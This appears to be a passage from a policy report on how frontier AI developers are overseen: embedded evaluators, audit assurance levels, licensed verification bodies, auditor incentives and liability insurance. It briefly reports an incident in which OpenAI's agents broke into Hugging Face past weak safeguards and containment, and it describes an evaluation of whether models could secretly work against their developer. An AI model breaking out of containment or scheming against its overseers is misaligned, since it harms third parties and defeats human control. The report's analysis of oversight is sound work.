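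A bad review has no automatic consequence. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case relied on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish this, but it did not have to withdraw the report or restrict a model. METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's next report in November.

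OpenAI handled disagreement in a similar way when it released an open model, gpt-oss, in 2025. It asked outsiders to review how it had estimated the worst that someone could do by retraining the model, then published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others. Readers could judge those reasons, but only OpenAI could decide whether the tests were good enough.

### Six days at OpenAI

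After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They initially had two days, but the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the inquiry grew to six days over three visits, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

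Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was too much material for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

OpenAI removed non-public information from the report, and the researchers changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. But they said they had been wary of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious accidents, and that this affected how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

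That is a reasonable concern, because an evaluator that loses access to every company can't protect anyone. The concern also shows how a developer can influence an evaluator without paying or threatening it. Clearinghouse examiners did not need a bank's invitation to examine it, so they had less reason to worry about offending the bank.

Evaluators can limit the damage from redactions by telling readers how much is missing. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without authorisation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, none of the companies had removed information important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to guess whether a company deleted the worst findings.

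### The September pledges

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months and ask staff why they made particular decisions, neither of which is possible in a short test before release.

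The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. The companies discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. The Indian Express, which carried the story, also reported that more than 200 researchers had signed a letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

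Anthropic improved its offer within days, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but it cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

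Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there with a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models operate. That may be true, but starting them in a lower tier also gives the company time to decide whether it likes their work.

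Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture doesn't meet that standard, and it would risk the joint business as well as the evaluation contract if Faculty criticised Anthropic too harshly.

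OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports; OpenAI chooses which staff they can speak to |
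| METR | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | METR sets its priorities within that run; a second assessment depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce | Examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of models' behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training and help fix faults | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

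ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and records from its monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. That is more access than outsiders usually get. Apollo's terms also include a sensible rule for what employees tell it: Apollo can't publish a claim based on a conversation unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can report the refusal.

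But these terms do not give evaluators an employee's access. They cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. None of the four is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the announcement a retreat from Altman's pledge. They have a grievance against the company, which reportedly accused them of improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration, but their criticism is consistent with the published terms.

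OpenAI said the agreements would help it meet its commitments under the White House accord. They may well do so, because the accord requires outside assessment but doesn't specify how to do it. Altman's September pledge was more demanding, and Anthropic has come closer to keeping its version, at least with METR. Either company could still offer evaluators worse terms next year.

### Four levels of assurance

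Readers need a way to tell a six-week study of selected files from a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far an auditor has checked a company's claims rather than taking them on trust.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly assesses particular systems. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the organisation as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

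A rating like this would make some of the differences in the previous section easier to see. METR's position at Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, while Transluce's approved selection of documents looks closer to AAL-1. Saying only that both companies had "independent evaluators" would hide this difference.

The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also cover models that a company uses only internally. An auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Because developers change their models constantly, each finding would come with conditions under which it stops being valid. For example, if an auditor tested a safeguard in March and the company replaced it in April, the finding would lapse.

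Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers. They also want a non-profit to audit the auditors, using standards that the government approves, and to have the power to revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. Congress created the board after accountants approved misleading accounts at Enron and WorldCom.

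Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions. They know the practical problems better than most, but they would also benefit if governments required more auditing. The paper acknowledges a more important limitation, that an audit is only useful if there are meaningful standards to audit against and strong incentives to meet them.

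### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to supply both in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators write their own detailed rules and compete to find cheaper or better ways to reach the outcome. The government checks their results and can take away their licences.

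This resembles the arrangement in nineteenth-century Prussia, where boiler owners had to have their boilers inspected but could choose the inspection association. But the Prussian state also had its own inspectors, who could take over if an association failed. Few governments have enough AI experts to do that. This shortage and the slowness of government rule-making are two of the main arguments for regulatory markets.

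In the five-firm example, the government could account for the public's losses when it sets the required outcome. A private regulator that had to meet a strict enough target would require the second precaution, even though its clients would prefer not to pay for it. Hadfield and Clark's plan therefore gives private bodies a large part in rule-making without letting the industry decide how much safety is required. But the plan depends on the government being able to define and measure the outcome, which is much easier for car crashes than for the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

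Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. The government would license private bodies to certify developers. A developer that joined and followed the rules would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. It would lose that protection if it behaved recklessly or deceived its certifier. The government could also revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

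Protection from lawsuits gives developers the kind of private benefit that keeps utilities in INPO, but it can leave victims without compensation. If a criminal used a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients might be unable to recover anything from the developer, and the criminal probably couldn't pay. Ball's exchange benefits the public only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for the claims that victims lose.

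The non-profit Fathom turned these ideas into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The licensed bodies are now usually called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### What California enacted

An early version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's plan. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Applicants had to explain how they would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape their developers' control. Designated bodies could certify a model and later withdraw the certificate. If a certified model injured someone, a court would presume its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise.

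According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), legislators removed the presumption and the attorney general's role from the bill. They next planned to give the work to a new AI standards and safety commission, but later chose the existing Government Operations Agency instead. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 9 September 2026.

The law mainly requires action from the agency, which must set up the selection and regulation of IVOs by 1 January 2028. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must show expertise in assessing AI risks, use credible methods and remain independent of the companies it assesses. It must also report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no earlier than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes until January 2028 to designate the first IVO, the first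 report might not arrive until 2029.

Using an IVO is voluntary for developers, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Without the presumption, a developer that pays for an assessment gets no special protection in court, although it could still offer a good report as evidence that it was careful. Customers and insurers might come to demand an assessment, as builders came to demand UL's mark. If they don't, California's approved verifiers may have few clients.

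Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It deals with AI auditors more broadly, and for a time SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol in a public state register and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A register helps customers check who an auditor is, but not whether the auditor's tests are any good. SB 813's requirements for expertise and methods come closer to establishing the quality of the tests.

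Illinois, by contrast, requires audits of frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, so a developer cannot save money by going without one. California is preparing a supply of approved verifiers, and the Illinois requirement could create demand for them if developers hired them for their Illinois audits. Neither law by itself prevents a developer from looking for a lenient auditor.

Other governments are testing approaches that fall between these two. Connecticut has created a pilot that lets its consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. The federal FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audits, so it could replace the Illinois requirement before anyone learns how well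 that requirement works.

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay their verifiers. A verifier that delays a release by three months may lose the client to one that needs three weeks. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors hired by the factories they inspected reported many illegal readings as legal. AI developers have more to spend than textile factories, and a verifier with only two or three large clients could hardly afford to lose one.

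Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Suppose a verifier could earn an extra $5 million by approving a weak safety plan, and its licence is worth $40 million in future profits. The threat of revocation would deter the verifier if the government had more than a one-in-eight chance of finding out and always revoked the licence when it did.

Both conditions are difficult to meet. If a state has approved only five verifiers, revoking one licence removes a fifth of them, and several developers may suddenly need a replacement. Officials might prefer to give a warning, and a verifier that expects this has less reason to fear losing its licence.

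Discovery is an even bigger problem when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1% chance a year that a developer causes one. A developer that runs a 5% risk is at five times the limit, but still has a 77% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe. Its verifier would look competent in the meantime. The government therefore has to check verifiers' work directly, for example by having other experts repeat some of their tests, rather than wait for disasters. That requires some of the public-sector expertise that licensing verifiers was supposed to make unnecessary, though much less than testing every AI model would.

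AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that the insurers who assess a risk lose their own money if they underestimate it.

### Two ways to reward an auditor

*Both eyes open* (2024), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, examines how a government should pay private auditors. In its model, AI companies race to build a new system, and a company that skips precautions moves faster but risks a disaster. Auditors choose whether to invest in good methods for detecting unsafe companies or to do cheaper, weaker work. Companies and auditors tend to copy whoever is earning more. The model crucially assumes that companies can learn how much effort an auditor makes and adjust their behaviour to it.

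Bova and colleagues modelled two ways for a government to reward auditors. Under a "bounty," the government pays an auditor only for catching unsafe behaviour. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government pays the auditor unless it discovers that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. In the model, bounties could easily fail, while vigilant incentives gave auditors a better reason to invest in detection.

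For example, suppose a thorough audit costs an auditor $3 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty is $10 million. Companies behave well when they face a thorough auditor, so the auditor spends the extra $3 million and catches nobody. It would have saved that money by doing a superficial audit. Auditors therefore stop being thorough, which leads companies to stop being careful.

Now suppose the government pays $5 million for every audit unless it later finds a violation that the auditor missed. A thorough auditor keeps $2 million after costs. A superficial auditor spends nothing extra, but its clients commit violations that it misses. If the government discovers 70% of these cases, the superficial auditor earns only $1.5 million on average, and thorough work pays better. If the government discovers only half of them, the superficial auditor earns $2.5 million on average, and superficial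 work pays better again. Thorough work pays better only when the government discovers more than 60% of these cases. Raising the payment to $10 million would lower that threshold to 30%.

The model supports the case for checking auditors' work, which was also part of the reform in Gujarat. It can't show how well this would work for AI, where there are only a few frontier developers and qualified auditors. They know each other, can bargain, and do much more than copy whoever earned the most last year. Government might also struggle to find even 30% of the problems that the best auditors missed. But the warning about bounties does not depend much on these details, because an auditor paid only for catching violations earns nothing by preventing them.

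### A pooled assessment fund

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent exploration of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. A pooled assessment fund would reduce this dependence by separating the company's payment from the auditor's income. Every frontier developer would pay a levy into the fund. The fund's managers, who could not work for a developer, would assign an evaluator to each company, pay the evaluator a fixed fee, and hire a second team to repeat some of the tests.

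The cost would be small for the industry. If 12 developers each needed six full-time evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, there would be 72 evaluators. At $1 million each, including expenses, they would cost $72 million a year, about what METR raised in six months. Repeat tests might add a fifth, bringing the total to $86.4 million. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion a year, a levy of less than 0.09% would cover that total.

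| Developer's yearly revenue | Levy | Cost of its own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $34.6 million | $7.2 million |
| $1 billion | $0.9 million | $7.2 million |
| $100 million | $0.09 million | $7.2 million |

A levy on revenue would answer much of the complaint that safety rules favour large companies, because the smallest developer would pay about a hundredth of what its assessment cost. But the largest developer would have a reason to leave, because it could hire six evaluators and a second team itself for $7.2 million, which would save it $27 million and let it choose the evaluators. A voluntary fund would probably lose its biggest contributors first, so the levy would have to be compulsory. The alternative is to charge every developer the same $7.2 million, which the largest could pay easily but the smallest could not pay at all.

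The fund would also need legal authority to send its evaluators into AI developers. If a developer could refuse an assigned evaluator, or restrict one to a few approved documents, it would regain much of the influence it lost by giving up control of the fee.

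## Insurance and shared liability among AI developers

An insurer that misses a danger has to pay for the accident, whereas a hired verifier might lose its licence. For this reason, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in AI Frontiers that the government should require frontier developers to buy liability insurance, which compensates people a company harms. Fire insurers funded UL's first tests for a similar reason. Of two related plans, one would have developers insure each other, and the other would have them pay damages that a bankrupt rival could not.

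### How an insurer would check a developer

Before selling a policy, the insurer would look at how much computing power a developer uses, how its models perform in safety tests and how widely customers use them. It could employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, who would answer to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The insurer would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could save money by disclosing more. Policies would run for a year and cover the developer's whole business. A new frontier training run or open release would trigger a fresh assessment, and the insurer could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem.

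Suppose weak security raises the yearly chance of a $500 million claim from 1% to 3%. The insurer's expected cost rises by $10 million, so it will raise the premium by about that much unless the developer improves its security. If the improvement costs $4 million, the developer saves money by making it. An auditor whom the developer pays $2 million does not bear the cost of a claim, and could lose the contract by insisting on the improvement.

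But insurers can also protect their money by helping clients avoid blame. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damning information, and on insurers that coached employers more on avoiding discrimination lawsuits than on avoiding discrimination. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if nobody proves it was careless. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed this for AI catastrophes, with a cap on liability and only developers liable, as reactor owners are for nuclear accidents. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. If courts don't hold developers responsible, their insurers have nothing to pay and little reason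 to inspect.

Weil thinks the government could oversee these insurers without AI expertise, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that they were solvent. This probably understates the job, because a regulator can't tell whether an insurer has enough money without some idea of what an AI accident might cost.

### Testing the conditions for success

Insurance creates moral hazard, but the insurer's inspections and conditions can also make the client more careful. Trout argues that the added care is most likely to outweigh the moral hazard when companies were taking too little care to begin with. He thinks frontier developers take too little care to prevent catastrophes, mainly because they are racing each other and their founders tend to be overconfident. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case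 of an accident. A premium might influence them more, since it is due every year and an accident may never happen. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that would benefit from a mandate, although it did not fund the paper.

Whether insurers succeed also depends on the clients, the risk, the type of insurer and how much insurers compete. The small number of frontier developers helps because a dozen large companies are easier to study than thousands of small ones, and insurers told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. But an insurer with only a dozen clients can't rely on losses averaging out across them. If each bought $2 billion of cover at a steep premium of 10%, the insurer would collect $2.4 billion a year, enough for one full claim but not two.

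Insurers also have little data on losses from AI. They often enter a new market by selling small policies and waiting to see what claims arrive, which is a poor way to learn about catastrophes. AI probably poses both dangers that insurers have recognised and dangers they have not considered. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even without much data, as nuclear insurers did before any reactor had melted down. They did much worse with dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic.

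Even for a known danger, an insurer may struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one. It might then base premiums mostly on size, which would give developers a reason to reduce their activity but not to make it safer. Trout replies that insurers can still require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require clients to use multi-factor authentication.

Correlated losses are a bigger problem. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. They are more afraid of a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. If 10,000 businesses each have a $1 million policy and the same fault harms all of them, insurers owe $10 billion. If only the developer were liable and it had a $2 billion policy, insurers would owe $2 billion. The victims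 would have to recover the other $8 billion from the developer or bear that loss themselves.

The worst losses would exceed what any insurer could pay. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, 800 times as much. An insurer with a $2 billion policy loses $2 billion whether a disaster causes $10 billion or $1 trillion in damage, so it has no reason to pay for a precaution that only keeps the smaller disaster from becoming the larger one.

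Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect these extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. The government could also share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

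Weil's other answer is that the precautions against ordinary and extreme accidents are largely the same. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face because of weak safeguards and failed containment, which could also lead to a much worse accident. This argument is persuasive for security and containment, but less so for a long delay to study a rare danger, which would cost the developer a lot and save its insurer almost nothing.

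### What insurers offered in 2026

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for most American business insurers, introduced forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies normally cover injuries to other people and damage to their property. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *Client Alert*. Three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, also asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so.

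The forms are optional, and many existing policies still covered AI losses in April, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). By July insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude more (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In September a think-tank reported that most insurers' policies did not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, 2026). In November *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who thinks insurers are removing AI cover faster than they are adding it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

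Those reports are mostly about businesses that use AI. For developers, the available policies are too small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers could afford and were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Some industry officials want the government to cover part of the liability.

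Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of coverage, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10% of the limit. He expects them to refuse limits much above $500 million. Smaller policies can still be useful, because insurers often test a model with simulations before they cover it.

### A mutual owned by the developers

Trout compares two ways to make insurance compulsory:

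| | Weaker mandate | Stronger mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Which harms | A wide range, including small accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers can exclude catastrophes | Insurers must cover the named catastrophes |
| Who can insure | Almost any insurer, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only financially strong insurers, and not the developer's own subsidiary |

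Under the weaker version, the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would only move money within the same company. The stronger version would avoid this, but ordinary insurers would probably not sell the required cover. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If they failed to agree, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

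A mutual returns unspent premiums to its members, so they all gain when one of them avoids an accident. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, as INPO does. The Institute for Law & AI points out that making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, and that an insurer covering the whole neighbourhood has more reason to count this benefit than the owner does. Similarly, a mutual that covered every frontier developer would have a reason to fund safety research that they could all use. Most of the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, including NEIL, which uses INPO's inspections.

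AI developers would find this harder than the utilities did. They compete directly and would not want a rival's engineers examining their training methods. A mutual also depends on its members for money. A catastrophe could empty the fund and also frighten customers away from AI, leaving the members less able to replenish it.

A compulsory mutual would have a lot of power, because a developer it refused to insure would have to stop work. Members could use this power to keep out a new competitor by requiring a precaution that only the largest companies can afford. An outside agency would need to hear appeals, as the SEC does for firms FINRA wants to expel. It would also need to check that the conditions for insurance were not too weak, since the members would be writing rules for themselves.

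### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier AI developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Insurers in many American states similarly cover what a failed insurer cannot pay. The plan would not require developers to form an insurer.

For example, suppose Developer A causes $60 billion of damage and can pay only $20 billion, including its insurance. Four other developers share the remaining $40 billion according to how risky they are:

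| Developer | Risk score | Payment | Payment if C's score were 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40 | $16 billion | $17.8 billion |
| C | 30 | $12 billion | $8.9 billion |
| D | 20 | $8 billion | $8.9 billion |
| E | 10 | $4 billion | $4.4 billion |

C would save $3.1 billion by lowering its score before the accident. The score is meant to reward safer developers, whereas the Price-Anderson pool charges every large reactor the same. But Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests calculating the score from inputs such as computing power and revenue, much as American bank regulators use a formula to charge for deposit insurance. Those inputs mostly measure size, so C could lower its score by training smaller models but not by guarding them better, unless the formula also used inspection results.

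The plan would still make the industry take into account losses that now fall on the public. Suppose A could halve a 1% yearly chance of this accident by spending $250 million a year. That would save A an average of $100 million a year, too little to justify the spending. It would also save the other four $200 million a year, so the five together would gain $50 million. Without shared liability, that $200 million benefit would go to potential victims, who have no say in A's decision.

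Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, sharing tools that keep AI systems under control, and perhaps forming a mutual. But B can't make A spend the $250 million just because B would benefit. Shared liability also gives B, C, D and E a reason to help A defeat the victims' lawsuits. And the scheme could bankrupt E, which did nothing wrong, if E can't pay $4 billion and the law doesn't limit each payment.

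### How sharing costs can reduce care

When the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, petrol prices rose, and other oil companies stood to profit. A consortium of oil companies was responsible for cleaning up its members' spills. *Collusion Through Insurance* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1990) showed how sharing clean-up costs could raise the companies' profits by making them less careful.

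The model has two oil companies. A company that has a spill loses its profit for that period and must pay for the clean-up, while its rival sells at a higher price. Suppose each company earns $100 million if neither has a spill, but $160 million if only its rival does. A clean-up costs $200 million, and each company has a 10% chance of a spill. A company can reduce its chance to 9% by spending $2.8 million.

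1. If each company pays for its own spills, it takes the precaution. Avoiding a spill saves it the $200 million clean-up and an average of $106 million in profit, so a one-point reduction in risk is worth $3.06 million.
2. The precaution costs its rival money. There is a 90% chance that the rival is operating and would earn an extra $60 million from the spill, so the rival loses $0.54 million on average. The precaution is worth only $2.52 million to the two companies together, less than it costs.
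3. The companies would therefore earn more if both skipped it. They cannot simply agree to do so, because each would do better by taking the precaution while its rival had spills, and antitrust law would forbid the agreement anyway.
4. If they split clean-up costs equally, a company saves only $100 million of the clean-up by avoiding its own spill. The precaution is now worth $2.06 million to it, so both companies skip it. There are more spills, and each company's average profit rises by about $0.3 million.

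Dekel and Scotchmer do not claim that oil companies planned spills. They show that the overall effect on society is ambiguous, because companies might otherwise take more care than is efficient. Such excessive care is less likely when a spill causes damage that nobody can clean up.

For AI, the collusion part of the argument depends on whether rivals gain from an accident. If a developer had to withdraw a faulty model, its customers might switch to a competitor. After a catastrophe, fear and new laws would probably hurt every developer, so they would not jointly want less care. But sharing the cost would still weaken each developer's own reason to be careful. In the five-firm example, a firm that skips its precaution saves 4 and gains 2 after subtracting its expected accident costs. If the firms split the 100 that an accident costs the firm at fault, that firm's expected cost falls to 0.4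 and its gain rises to 3.6. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 8 to 14.4.

This supports the usual reply, that firms should share costs only if they also accept inspections and penalties. Friedman adds that developers who expect their rivals to become careless will watch them more closely. But wanting to inspect a rival does not give a developer access to the rival's computers. Each developer would also prefer that the others confront an offender.

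Friedman's best protection against moral hazard is to make the developer at fault pay everything it can before the others contribute. In the example, A pays $20 billion with or without the plan, so sharing the rest does not make it less careful. He is also open to letting the others contribute sooner, because a bankrupt developer's staff and technology might go to a less scrupulous company. If A paid only the first $5 billion, its precaution would save it $25 million a year instead of $100 million. Friedman suggests that A could repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of its incentive to be careful if A survived.

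A mutual can't use the same protection, because it pays claims while the member at fault is still solvent. It can make members pay the first part of each loss and charge riskier members more, but it depends much more on good inspections. Trout cites studies in which insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced accidents, while insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes increased pollution. Sharing the cost of catastrophes can therefore work, but the developers should not control both the inspections and the penalties, because they could agree to be lenient with one another, and the public would bear any loss too large for the fund.
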